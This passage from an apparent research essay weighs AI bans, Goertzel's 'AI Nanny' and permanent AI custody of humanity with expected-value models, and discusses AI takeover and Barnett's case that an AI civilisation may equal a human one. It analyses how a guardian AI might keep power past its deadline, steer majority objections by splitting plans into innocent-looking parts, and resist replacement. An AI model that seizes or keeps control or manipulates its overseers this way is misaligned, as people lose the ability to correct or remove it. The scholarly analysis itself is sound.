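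If a ban would cut the risk from 20% to 5%, q must be below 0.15/0.95, or about 16%. With a constant release rate and the illustrative background risk, q reaches this limit when the ban's average length is just under 1,900 years.

The highest acceptable chance that a ban becomes permanent depends heavily on how dangerous people think AI is. If a ban cuts the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 5%, that limit is 47%. If it cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, the limit is only about 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares, who regard catastrophe as almost certain without a ban, could accept one that was very likely to become permanent. Barnett, who is much more hopeful about AI, has far less reason to risk a permanent ban.

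Other dangers lower the 16% limit. AI Impacts cites Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. If that risk stayed constant and the ban would otherwise last a century on average, the chance that the ban is never lifted would have to be below about 13%.

The blogger Scott Alexander is much more pessimistic. He thinks that without AI, humanity has at least a 50% chance of ending up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within 100 years. If that meant a 50% chance of an existential catastrophe each century, even a ban that was certain to be temporary would fail the test. But much of what he fears is stagnation and bad government, from which countries can recover. He still thinks short, carefully designed pauses could be worthwhile.

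The 16% limit is also based on the assumption that humanity can't settle the galaxies without advanced AI. AI Impacts expects progress outside AI to continue and is particularly excited about fusion and space colonisation. If people under a permanent AI ban could still expect to achieve half of the future's value, the limit would rise from 16% to 33%. It would stay at 16% under a broad freeze on technology, which would stop spacecraft development too.

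Enforcement affects both q and the reduction in risk. Barnett fears that a lasting ban would require a worldwide police state, because any country could grow enormously rich by breaking it, much as tax havens profit by undercutting other countries. He doubts that anything milder could hold for more than a few decades. If he is right, most bans would collapse long before they became permanent. One reader of his essay expected this, arguing that governments would almost certainly choose AI over totalitarianism. But Barnett thinks that if a worldwide police state did form, its people might come to see a lack of progress as natural over the centuries.

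AI Impacts thinks ordinary laws could be enough to enforce a ban, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and governments can prosecute researchers wherever they work. It also doubts that a police state would last longer than normal regulation if even its own elite stopped believing in it. Bostrom thinks a ban is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a mass movement makes the idea of superintelligence shameful.

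Weaker enforcement would make a permanent ban less likely, but it might let dangerous projects continue in secret. If a loosely enforced ban cut the risk only from 20% to 15%, its chance of becoming permanent would have to be below about 6% for the ban to be worthwhile.

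## An AI that holds technology back until people are ready

An AI might enforce a ban better than governments could, and then give up power on a fixed date. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed such a system in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He wants a Singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, but thinks people need time to learn how to start one safely. His "AI Nanny" would protect them in the meantime.

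He returned to the idea in a journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), which considers using this guardian either to delay the Singularity until people understood it better or to prevent it "eternally". The guardian would have the same intelligence and surveillance powers in either case, so a single goal in its program could make the difference between a delay and an existential catastrophe.

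### The guardian's job

Goertzel's guardian would be smarter than people by roughly as much as people are smarter than apes, which he regards as only mildly superhuman. It would watch the world through surveillance systems and control a vast number of robots. Its goals would include abolishing disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and stopping any technology that might prevent it from doing its job.

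It would also have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, quickly raising its own intelligence or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. If thoughtful people suggested that it was misinterpreting its goals, it would have to consider that they might be right. It would have to give up control of the world within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls "somewhat arbitrary".

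The guardian AI would hand its control to a more intelligent AI, not to people. Goertzel expects people to spend the wait learning what kind of AI they want. But the guardian could follow its instructions exactly and still leave people under a ruler they couldn't remove.

Goertzel thinks nobody can stop technology from advancing, because a country that stopped would give its rivals an opportunity. As technology advances, people can do more damage with less money and skill, and governments find it harder to catch them. He also thinks a guardian would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely start a Singularity. His guardian has an end date because he considers a permanent or very long halt undesirable. He admits that the idea is "odious", but says government is too.

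MIRI's treaty drafts rely on governments being able to stop AI development by agreement. Goertzel doubts that they can, but he accepts that his guardian could be installed only if one group imposed it on everyone else or powerful governments cooperated more closely than they do today. If governments could agree to put a machine in charge of the world, they could probably also agree to a treaty that stops AI development.

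In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a guardian AI is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, somebody would probably have built a more intelligent AI without its restrictions. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, but Chalmers doubts that such coordination is feasible. He warns that a single breakaway project could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried to build a guardian.

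### Could people end it early?

Goertzel considered what would happen if people learned to build a safe superintelligence after only 20 years. He accepted that they would have to wait another 180, but thought this would matter little because they would be alive and enjoying themselves. His phrase "within 200 years" would permit an earlier handover, but he answered as if the date were fixed. He replied only "Oops" to the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw soon after the guardian took over, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

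This freeze is therefore temporary if the guardian works as intended, but people can't revise it. The guardian has to consider that it may have misunderstood its instructions, but it has no duty to change course because people have changed their minds about them. Its inhibition against unpopular actions might help, but only if staying in power counts as an action. Sienicki and Sienicki describe lasting coexistence with AI as an arrangement in which people can still effectively correct, restrict and replace the AI. Goertzel's guardian would fail at least the replacement condition for two centuries.

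Designers could make the freeze revisable by letting a majority vote end it. A reader commenting on Althaus's *LINK* (2011), an online post about the proposal, criticised the rule about majority opposition, and the same criticism would apply to a vote. People's objections to a plan depend on how it is presented, which the guardian could influence. It could divide an objectionable plan into parts that each looked innocent. People might also come to trust the guardian so completely that they never objected to anything.

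An override held by a few people would avoid these problems, but those people could then control the world. Goertzel discusses the fear that the developers might secretly build one for themselves. He replies that they have a reason not to, because rivals who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. He adds that an open, international project would also reduce the danger.

Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, considers Goertzel's guardian too intelligent to control easily. He proposes a global surveillance state that uses narrow AI, which can do only particular tasks, to police dangerous projects. People might then keep the power to change the rules the AI enforces, so they could revise the freeze. In practice, that power would belong to whoever ran the surveillance state.

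### How likely the handover has to be

Suppose the guardian's freeze lasts the full 200 years. At the illustrative background risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, a human freeze of the same length retains about 98% of the future's value. Let H be the chance that the guardian gives up control, and assume for now that development then resumes. If g is the yearly background risk that remains under the guardian's rule, the two freezes retain the same share when

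**H = exp(−(h − g)T)**

The delay loss cancels because both freezes last equally long. If the guardian removes nearly all other danger, g is close to zero and H has to be about 98%. If it removes only half, H has to be 99%.

The answer depends heavily on how dangerous the human freeze would be. The table assumes that the guardian rules for 200 years and removes all other danger.

| Human freeze | Chance of handover needed to match it |
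|---|---|
| Lifted after 20 years, with a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year | 99.8% |
| 200 years, with a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year | 98% |
| 200 years, with Ord's risk from engineered pandemics (1 in 30 per century) | 93% |
| 200 years, with a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year | 82% |
| 200 years, with a risk of 1 in 100 a year | 14% |

Goertzel expects ever smaller groups to be able to do ever greater harm, so he would probably place the world towards the bottom of the table. The first row shows the disadvantage of his fixed date. If people solved the problem in 20 years and could lift their own ban, the guardian's chance of failing to hand over would have to be a tenth of that in the second row.

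These figures also assume that the next stage goes equally well after either freeze. If research under the guardian's protection reduced the risk from the eventual superintelligence to 3%, compared with 5% after a human freeze, a 96% chance of handover would be enough in the second row.

People now alive have much more reason to prefer the guardian. Bostrom's figure for the yearly chance of death in a world with superintelligence is 1 in 1,400. If the guardian held everyone's risk at that level, about 87% of people now alive would live to see the handover. At his rate for a world without superintelligence, fewer than 1% would survive a human freeze of 200 years.

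### Reasons to doubt a 98% chance

The handover will happen only if the guardian takes power with the goals its designers intended, keeps them for two centuries, recognises a suitable successor and hands over power to it. If each step has a 99% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of a handover is about 96%. For that chance to reach 98%, each step would need a chance of about 99.5%.

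GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an argument by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that building a safe guardian would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel replies to this kind of objection that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically redesigns itself, and that his guardian would not redesign itself this way. This does make the task easier, but the designers would still have to define harm, majority opposition and threatening technology, and a mistake could be disastrous because the guardian would control the world.

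A ban on redesign would not guarantee stable goals either. The reader who criticised the majority rule also pointed out that the guardian's goals could drift as changes in the world affected what its definitions covered. After 200 years, for example, some people might have merged with machines, and the guardian would have to decide whether they were still "human" and whether their opposition still counted.

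Goertzel dismisses the fear that the guardian would want to keep power. He says that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that arguments about AI systems seeking power mainly concern systems that compete for survival. However, even an AI without rivals could have a reason to keep power, since power helps with almost any goal. The guardian's own goals might also conflict. If it had to protect people from disease and dangerous technology, it might see handing the world to a more intelligent AI that it couldn't predict as a serious threat to them.

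People might also choose to keep the guardian. Another reader of Althaus's post compared the proposal to Britain's income tax, which was introduced as a temporary measure in 1842 and still expires every year, but Parliament always renews it. Goertzel suggests relaunching the guardian for another couple of centuries if the hard problems remain unsolved. Suppose each term carries a 2% chance that the guardian never gives up control. On average, about 96% of the future survives if people relaunch it after half of all successful terms, but only 83% if they relaunch it after nine in ten.

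Goertzel says people should learn how the guardian behaves before giving it too much power. Researchers might give test systems temporary control of a factory or a city and see whether the systems gave it up on time. If 149 independent trials all succeeded, researchers could be 95% confident that the failure rate in such trials was below 2%. But copies of one system would share the same flaws, so their trials wouldn't be independent. A system might also give up a city only because people could take it back by force, which they couldn't do if the system controlled the world.

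Short trials are also weak evidence that a guardian would rule safely for 200 years. Keeping the total chance of failure to 2% over that period requires a yearly chance of about 1 in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 30,000 years of combined operation without a failure, such as 1,000 systems running for 30 years. A mathematical proof that the guardian's goals could not change might be better evidence, but it would not show that the designers had chosen the right goals or that the definitions would still fit the world in 200 years.

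To be 98% confident, people would therefore probably need long trials with real power at stake, a detailed understanding of how the system chooses its actions, and a way to remove it without its cooperation. A removal mechanism that worked would also let people end the freeze early. But it would weaken the guardian's protection, because anyone who gained control of the mechanism could restart dangerous research.

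### Resuming after a faithful handover

A guardian AI could give up control on time and still leave behind people who could no longer develop advanced technology. Six or seven generations would have grown up with machines that supplied whatever they needed and stopped dangerous research. The last people who had built powerful AI without supervision might have died, or their skills might no longer apply.

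Goertzel expects research to continue throughout the 200 years, which would help people keep their skills. But the guardian also has to prevent technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its goals, and the reader who warned about drifting goals noted that a more intelligent AI is one of them. People would need research and prototypes to prepare a successor. Carl Shulman suggested in the same discussion that the ban would probably cover only unauthorised or unsupervised work. Research on a successor could then continue, but the guardian would decide how much people learn about replacing it.

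People might also stop wanting to resume technological development. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that an ideology could persuade humanity to let AI systems set its goals. Some people already argue that AI should succeed humanity, and in 2015 there was an attempt to found a religion that would worship an AI godhead. These movements are small, but they would have a much stronger argument after an AI had ruled competently for two centuries and abolished disease.

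Political institutions could decline too. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) discusses Robert Dahl's objection to rule by wise guardians, which is that no group of people has shown the necessary knowledge and virtue. A superintelligent guardian might have the knowledge. But in Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, even a perfectly benevolent ruler dominates people who cannot effectively contest its decisions. Courts and parliaments could not overrule Goertzel's guardian, the most powerful decision-maker in the world, and after 200 years they might have little idea how to control its successor.

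This raises the standard for the handover. If there is a 5% chance that people never resume development, even a guardian that is certain to give up control preserves only 95% of the future's value on average, less than the human freeze does. A temporary loss of ability would also matter, because the guardian would no longer be protecting people while they recovered. If they needed 1,000 years to relearn what they had lost, and the background risk returned to 1 in 10,000 a year, they would lose almost 10% of the future's value on average. A one-in-five chance of such a setback would use up nearly all of the 2% margin, even if the handover itself were certain.

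## An AI that keeps humanity alive but frozen for good

Goertzel wanted his guardian to give up control within 200 years. In this scenario, an AI keeps control forever. People live safely on Earth and have everything they need, but science and economic growth have ended and nobody can lift the AI's limits. The AI has no plans of its own for space, so the rest of the universe goes unused.

A world like this could come about without a coup. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual route, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can't realistically take them back. Governments could also create it on purpose, by asking an AI to enforce a ban on technology and leaving out any means of repeal.

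Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. The frozen Earth fits best under permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, the point at which its control over nature is close to the greatest possible. But Bostrom counted all intelligent life that began on Earth as humanity, so if the AI itself had reached maturity, the case would fall under "flawed realisation", in which a civilisation reaches maturity but in a hopelessly defective way. The loss is the same in either case, because nobody uses the galaxies.

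### How much of the future is left

Bostrom estimated that at least 10¹⁶ more people could live on Earth, assuming a population of a billion, lives of a century, and a planet that stays habitable for another billion years. With today's population, the figure would be closer to 10¹⁷. He and two colleagues later estimated that about 10³⁵ people could live around other stars.

If value grows in proportion to the number of lives, the frozen Earth keeps one part in 10¹⁹ of what humanity could have had. If digital minds count too, the estimated number of lives among the stars rises to 10⁵⁸, and the frozen Earth keeps one part in 10⁴². On this view the freeze is almost exactly as bad as extinction, even though it allows over a million times as many lives as there are people today.

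That conclusion has a consequence few people would accept. If value is proportional to lives, people should reject the freeze in favor of a gamble between reaching the stars and extinction whenever the chance of reaching the stars is better than 1 in 10¹⁹. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2020) calls choices "Pascalian" when a tiny chance of an astronomical payoff decides them. He thinks there are reasonable grounds to distrust the usual reasoning in such cases, but admits that nobody has pinpointed where it goes wrong.

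Another way to avoid the gamble is to deny that value is proportional to lives. Suppose value grows with the logarithm of the number of lives, so that every tenfold increase adds the same amount. The frozen Earth then scores 16 and the settled universe 35, so the freeze keeps 46% of the value. People should then refuse the gamble unless it has at least a 46% chance of success.

The 46% figure depends on assigning zero value to a future with just one life in it. But roughly 10¹¹ people have already lived, and extinction would not undo their lives. If value depends on the number of people who ever live, extinction scores 11, the freeze 16 and the stars 35. The freeze then secures 5 of the 24 points between extinction and the stars, or 21%.

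Ord's framework excludes both versions. It adds up value year by year, so the worth of a new life cannot depend on how many people lived thousands of years earlier. It allows extra people to matter less when many others are alive at the same time. If the 10³⁵ lives were spread over a billion years, about 10²⁸ people would be alive at once, compared with 10⁹ on the frozen Earth. If each year's value is proportional to the logarithm of the population, the freeze keeps 9/28 of the value, or 32%. But each additional year still counts in full, and Ord notes that people who moved to younger stars could last at least a thousand times as long as Earth will. If they lasted a thousand times as long, the freeze would keep only about 0.03% of the value.

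| How value grows | Share kept by the frozen Earth |
|---|---|
| In proportion to biological lives | 1 part in 10¹⁹ |
| In proportion to lives, including digital minds | 1 part in 10⁴² |
| With the logarithm of future lives | 46% |
| With the logarithm of all lives, past and future | 21% |
| With the logarithm of the population each year, for a billion years | 32% |
| The same, if people among the stars last 1,000 times as long | 0.03% |

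So the freeze is nearly as bad as extinction if value is proportional to the number of lives, but it may be much less bad if each extra life adds less value than the one before. Ord says there is much disagreement about how to value a larger civilisation, and astronomy will not settle it. The logarithm is only one example of how value might grow more slowly as lives are added. If value had a firm ceiling, reached before the 10¹⁶th life, the freeze would lose nothing.

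Measuring value by the logarithm of total lives makes a permanent freeze even worse relative to a temporary one. A century's delay reduces the number of lives humanity could have among the stars by about 2 parts in 100 million, and on the logarithmic views these are the lives that add least, because so many others exist. The permanent freeze is about 50 million times as bad as the delay on the proportional view, and about 2 billion times as bad on either of the views that use the logarithm of total lives.

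### Could an AI hold the limits in place?

All of this assumes that the freeze is permanent, and no human institution has ever been permanent. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because AI could lock in the course of society for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he says the lock-in claim is one of the weakest parts of his argument and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

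Riedel later developed the case with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume that AI can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and argue that it would then be feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

The institution would first have to preserve its goal. Written laws do this poorly, because later generations have to guess how the words apply to situations the drafters never imagined. An AI-run institution could store an entire mind that understood the goal and ask it about each new case. Copying errors would hardly matter. Suppose the institution keeps nine copies of every bit of that mind, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. If it compares the copies annually and restores the majority version, it loses a bit only when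 at least five copies flip in the same year. The chance of that is roughly 1 in 10²⁸ per bit per year. For a mind of 10¹⁵ bits, the chance of a single error in a billion years is about 1 in 8,000. This calculation assumes the copies fail independently, so the real threats are a worldwide disaster and deliberate sabotage, which could damage many copies at once.

Storing a goal perfectly doesn't help if the AI systems doing the work stop pursuing it. People's values seem to be a mix of habits and intuitions that experience can change, and AI values may be similar. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind, whose values would have had no time to drift. It could also brief several copies differently and let them debate or vote. For routine work, it could regularly reset the systems to a tested state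 and have others watch them for signs of doubt.

Finally, the institution would need to survive. Finnveden and colleagues assume it begins with unchallenged military and economic power. It could then keep spare equipment all over the planet and energy sources that would work even if dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sun. It could also watch people closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for space. The remaining threats would be aliens, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources and a physical event that affected the whole universe.

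A frozen world may be the easiest kind to preserve in this way. An institution that encouraged science would keep facing situations its founders had never considered, and each might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues mention halting technological and social progress as an extreme way to prevent this, since an AI would have little to learn in a stagnant society. But they also note that an institution that stopped progress too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

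The argument is strongest on memory and weaker on values. Finnveden and colleagues conclude only that an institution could "more likely than not" remove every internal source of value drift. They also allow that institutions that reflected freely on ethics might all end up with similar aims. An AI that kept thinking about whether it should hold people back might therefore decide to stop. They discuss what is feasible but say very little about how likely anyone is to do it. Their institution needs designers who know how to give AI a chosen goal. An AI that had seized power would not need them, but it would have to build the safeguards itself. It would have good reason to, because a later version with different goals would not pursue its present ones.

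### When custody fails

Tarsney's paper gives reasons to doubt that any arrangement lasts so long. He considers an attempt to make a lasting difference to the world, such as spending $1 million to prevent an extinction that would otherwise happen in the next 1,000 years. Even if it succeeds, something will eventually cancel the difference it made. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have replaced it anyway. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events. If they happen at a yearly rate r, the chance that the original difference still matters after t years is

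**exp(−rt)**

Tarsney used extinction as his example mainly because it was easy to quantify. In the 2023 version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, he notes that the model also applies to lasting changes in political institutions or moral values. He had suggested in 2020 that such changes are relatively easy to undo, so their r may be higher. AI custody is a political arrangement, so by this reasoning it should be less durable than extinction.

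If the AI's control were even a little less durable, most of the future could survive. If that control lasted ten million years on average, about 0.2% of the reachable galaxies would slip out of range in that time. People who were still there when the AI failed, and who went on to settle space, would retain about 99.8% of the future's value. The "millions of years" that Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about would therefore be a long delay. The freeze would be a permanent loss in its own right only if the AI kept control for something like a billion years.

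The table applies the retained-share formula to custody that ends at a random time. Both columns assume that humans die out when Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, unless custody ends first.

| Average time until custody fails | Retained share, no other danger | Retained share, extinction risk of one in a million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million years | 99.8% | 9% |
| 100 million years | 98% | 1% |
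| 1 billion years | 58% | 0.1% |
| 10 billion years | 9% | 0.01% |
| 1 trillion years | 0.09% | 0.0001% |

The last column uses the typical extinction rate of a mammal species. At that rate, humanity would probably go extinct before the AI's custody failed. A capable AI could presumably make the rate much lower by deflecting asteroids and stopping epidemics, so the first column may be more accurate, but only if the AI protects people almost perfectly.

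People also have to survive the failure. After ten million years in which machines had grown all the food and cured every disease, a sudden breakdown might kill everyone. If the chance of that is one in two, the expected loss is half the future, which is 250 times the loss from the delay. Ten million years is also about ten times as long as a typical mammal species lasts, so the survivors might be a different species, adapted to living under supervision.

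The galaxies also have to be available. In this case the AI has left them alone, but another civilisation might have taken them. Tarsney cites research in which plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude, so we can't usefully estimate the probability that the galaxies are available.

An average failure rate can also hide most of the danger. Suppose there is a 50% chance that custody fails at a rate of once in a million years and a 50% chance that it never fails. Half of the future's expected value is lost, even though the average rate of one failure in two million years looks harmless. The expected loss depends on the chance that custody is close to perfectly stable. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that custody lasts for the trillions of years described in *AGI and Lock-in* should expect to lose about 30% of the future,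 even if every other kind of custody would soon collapse.

Tarsney offers one reason to keep that chance low. None of the existential risks that most worry people today were imaginable 200 years ago, so our inability to think of what would bring down a well-designed AI is only weak evidence that nothing will. This is a good point about ordinary civilisations, but it is less convincing about a frozen one, because the dangers that surprised people came mostly from new technology, which a frozen civilisation doesn't develop.

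If humanity died out in an ordinary disaster, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth and settle the galaxies instead. Tarsney thinks replacements of any kind, including aliens, plausibly arrive no more than once in a million years. If one arrived even once in ten million years, and its civilisation was worth as much as ours, extinction would only delay that settlement, as a pause would. An AI that prevented any successor for billions of years would then be worse for the long-run future than extinction. Nobody knows the real rate, because our own species is the only known example, and we were bound to observe that one however rare intelligent species are.

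### If the future is short anyway

So far, the comparison has assumed that a free humanity could expect an enormous future. David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues that people who think existential risk is high are not entitled to assume this. In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord, every century of human existence is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

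**v(1 − r)/r**

The future is worth four centuries if r is 20% and 999 centuries if r is 0.1%. In this model, removing all of the present century's risk adds only one century's worth of value, however high the risk was, because the risk returns in the next century.

In a world like this, a century's delay is no longer trivial. Humanity has a 20% chance of dying out during it, so the expected loss is about a fifth of whatever would have followed. If later centuries would be far better than the present one, a permanent freeze still loses nearly everything, but that is only about five times as bad as the century's delay, compared with 50 million times as bad in the earlier estimate.

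The usual reply is that the danger will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but has yet to learn how to manage it. Thorstad models this as N dangerous centuries with risk r, followed by a lower risk s for ever after. The future is then worth

**v × {[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] × (1 − r)/r + (1 − r)ᴺ × (1 − s)/s}**

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, the future is worth about 640 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the future is worth only about 15, and if it lasts 50, about four, the same as if the risk never fell. Thorstad compares this to someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend and should do everything possible to reach Monday. Someone who faces the same odds every day for a year will almost certainly die whatever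 they do, and might as well enjoy the time.

Thorstad then asks why the risk should fall so far and so soon. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how that would work. Greater unity among nations, for example, might make governments care about everyone in the world instead of only their own citizens. But India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's population, so for them this would increase the importance of reducing the risk less than sevenfold. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk of all kinds. Thorstad also doubts that a few colonists on Mars could defeat an AI that had taken control of the Earth.

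He is persuasive that none of these hopes makes a rapid fall in risk likely, but the future could still be long on average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever, and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% per century after two centuries. The future is then worth about 68 centuries on average, almost all of which comes from the 10% possibility. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion from much smaller probabilities, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance that civilisation becomes very stable, but a 10% chance is large enough to avoid worries about Pascalian reasoning.

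Thorstad's objection more seriously weakens the claim that delay loses little. Even if the time of perils will end, a freeze that prolongs it by a century at 20% risk still loses a fifth of the future's expected value. A freeze can avoid much of this loss only by removing much of the danger. Ord puts the total risk over the next century at 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at about 1 in 10, so a century-long ban that eliminated the risk from AI would leave a risk of about 7%.

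High risk also reduces what people lose by staying on Earth, because a civilisation that soon dies out doesn't get far into space. If each century were worth v more than the one before, a population stuck at today's level would keep a share of the total exactly equal to r. For a more detailed comparison, Tarsney's paper models one civilisation that spreads through the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, starting in the year 3020, and another that stays on Earth and never grows. Dividing the value of the second by the value of the first gives the share that the Earth-bound civilisation keeps.

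| Risk per year | Risk per century | Share kept by staying on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 97% |
| 0.22% | 20% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3.5% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 4 parts in 100 million |

The table gives both civilisations the same extinction risk, but an AI that froze humanity might also make it much safer. At a risk of one in a million a year, a frozen population could expect to last about 10,000 centuries. On Tarsney's figures, that would be worth roughly 600 times as much as a free civilisation that spread through space at a risk of 20% a century. Anyone who believes the risk will stay at 20% a century should welcome a safe and permanent freeze, unless freedom itself is worth a great deal.

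AI custody would end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single controller. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote because the questions it raises are too large for one paper.

It is hard to believe both that an AI could keep humanity in custody for millions of years and that a free humanity would always face a 20% risk each century. If an AI can keep the world stable for that long, a less restrictive AI could probably protect people while letting them explore, so the freeze would deprive them of an enormous future. If nothing can lower the risk, custody should also fail, or the people under it should die out, within about five centuries on average. Both beliefs can be true only if freedom itself creates the danger, for instance because some future invention would let any small group kill everyone and no AI could allow research without allowing that invention.

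## An AI that freezes humanity and builds its own civilisation

Suppose an AI keeps people in permanent custody on Earth but settles the galaxies itself. People on Earth might not notice any difference from the earlier case, where the galaxies stayed empty. On the impersonal view, though, custody was so bad in that case because nobody used the galaxies. If the AI builds a civilisation as good as the one people would have built, this view implies that hardly any value is lost.

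Bostrom's broad definition of humanity already allows for this, as do other definitions. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, notes that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. An AI that met this definition could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction in their sense. Two people who agree that humanity should survive may therefore want very different futures. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Bostrom's former institute sometimes used "x-risk" for threats to all Earth-originating intelligence and "hx-risk" for threats to humans alone.

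*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the claim that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe as a separate premise, and accepts that someone optimistic about the AIs' plans might reject it. It is also unclear how to measure the loss. One could compare the best future still possible with the best one possible before disempowerment, or compare expected values, which requires estimating how well people would have done if they had stayed in charge.

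### Barnett's argument

In a 2025 essay, Barnett argued that effective altruists usually defend delaying AI by combining Bostrom's astronomical-waste argument with the claim that AI is an existential risk that delay would reduce. This argument works only if an AI takeover is the kind of catastrophe Bostrom had in mind, and Barnett thinks it may not be.

Barnett compares an AI takeover with an asteroid that wipes out humanity and prevents any later civilisation from arising. The asteroid would eliminate everything the future might have contained, whereas after a takeover the AIs could still fill the universe with complex and flourishing life. An impartial utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible and doesn't care which species has it, therefore has no reason to prefer a human future as such. Barnett likens the change to the ordinary turnover of generations, in which everyone alive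 dies and new people take over. He still thinks it would be a disaster for everyone now alive to die. A freeze suits his argument better than extinction does, because people now alive would not have to die.

Barnett concludes that the astronomical-waste argument justifies delay only with the further premise that the AIs' civilisation would be worth less than ours. He finds that advocates of delay rarely defend this premise, and he suspects many of them are really motivated by attachment to the human species. Without the premise, he thinks the clearest trade-off is between the risk of a takeover and the benefits of early AI to people now alive.

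He finds it plausible that an AI civilisation would be as good as a human one, but he does not claim this in the essay. A year earlier, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considered three moral views and found that a long delay for alignment was clearly beneficial on only one of them, which was not total utilitarianism.

### What the pause is then worth

Let a be the value of the AI's civilisation as a fraction of the value of a good human-led future. A takeover then loses 1 − a. (On this scale, the lives of the people frozen on Earth are too few to matter.) If p₀ is the chance of a takeover without a pause and p₁ the chance after one, a pause of T years pays when

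**exp(−(h + d)T) × [1 − p₁(1 − a)] > 1 − p₀(1 − a)**

The table assumes a century-long pause that cuts the chance of a takeover from 20% to 5%, and the illustrative background risk of 0.01% a year. The third column gives the change in expected value as a percentage of a good human-led future. The last column shows how far the pause would have to cut the 20% risk to break even.

| Value of a | Loss from a takeover | Effect of the pause | Cut needed to break even |
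|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 200% | +29% | 0.3 percentage points |
| 0 | 100% | +14% | 0.8 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 50% | +6.5% | 1.8 percentage points |
| 1 | 0% | −1% | no cut is enough |

When a is 0, a takeover is as bad as extinction, and the earlier case for a pause still holds. When a is 0.5, a takeover is only half as bad, but this pause still gains far more than it loses. When a is −1, the AI's civilisation is as bad as a good human one would be good, so an empty universe would be better, and people should accept even a pause that reduces the risk only slightly.

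When a is 1, the pause is a mistake. It delays a harmless change of ownership and exposes everyone to a century of risk from nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, which, like Barnett's asteroid, could leave no civilisation at all.

But Barnett's argument works only if a is very close to 1. This pause is worthwhile whenever a is below about 0.93. If waiting lost us only the receding galaxies, the pause would be worthwhile unless the AI civilisation's value came within about one part in seven million of a good human one's. Delay can therefore be justified even if an AI civilisation would have a great deal of value.

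However, comparing an AI civilisation with a good human-led future may overstate what a takeover would lose. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, says the usual approach is to try to avoid futures worth roughly zero, and he includes misaligned AI takeover among them. But he argues in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) that even if humanity survives, it will probably achieve only a small fraction of what it could. If the likely human future were worth a tenth of a good one, an AI civilisation with an a of 0.1 would be worth just as much, so a takeover would lose nothing.

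The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, is more pessimistic about people. He guesses that a world run without much moral thought would have less than 10% of the value of a good compromise between moral theories, which would itself have less than 10% of the value of the best world. AIs that reasoned carefully about ethics might therefore do over a hundred times as well as people would by default. But he would hand over power only to AIs that had given strong evidence of having no hidden aims, that would change their values for good reasons, and that had already handled smaller decisions well. His case for handing over power therefore doesn't cover an AI that seized control before passing these tests.

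### Would the AI's civilisation be worth anything?

An AI could build a vast civilisation without experiencing any of it. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* discusses a proposal to prepare AI successors as insurance against human extinction. On some theories, knowledge, achievement and satisfied desires are good for a being even if it feels nothing. The commentary tests this idea by asking how many people would accept extra years of life without any awareness in return for encyclopaedic knowledge or brilliance at chess. Few would, and a galaxy full of such accomplished but unconscious beings, with no conscious observers, seems no better.

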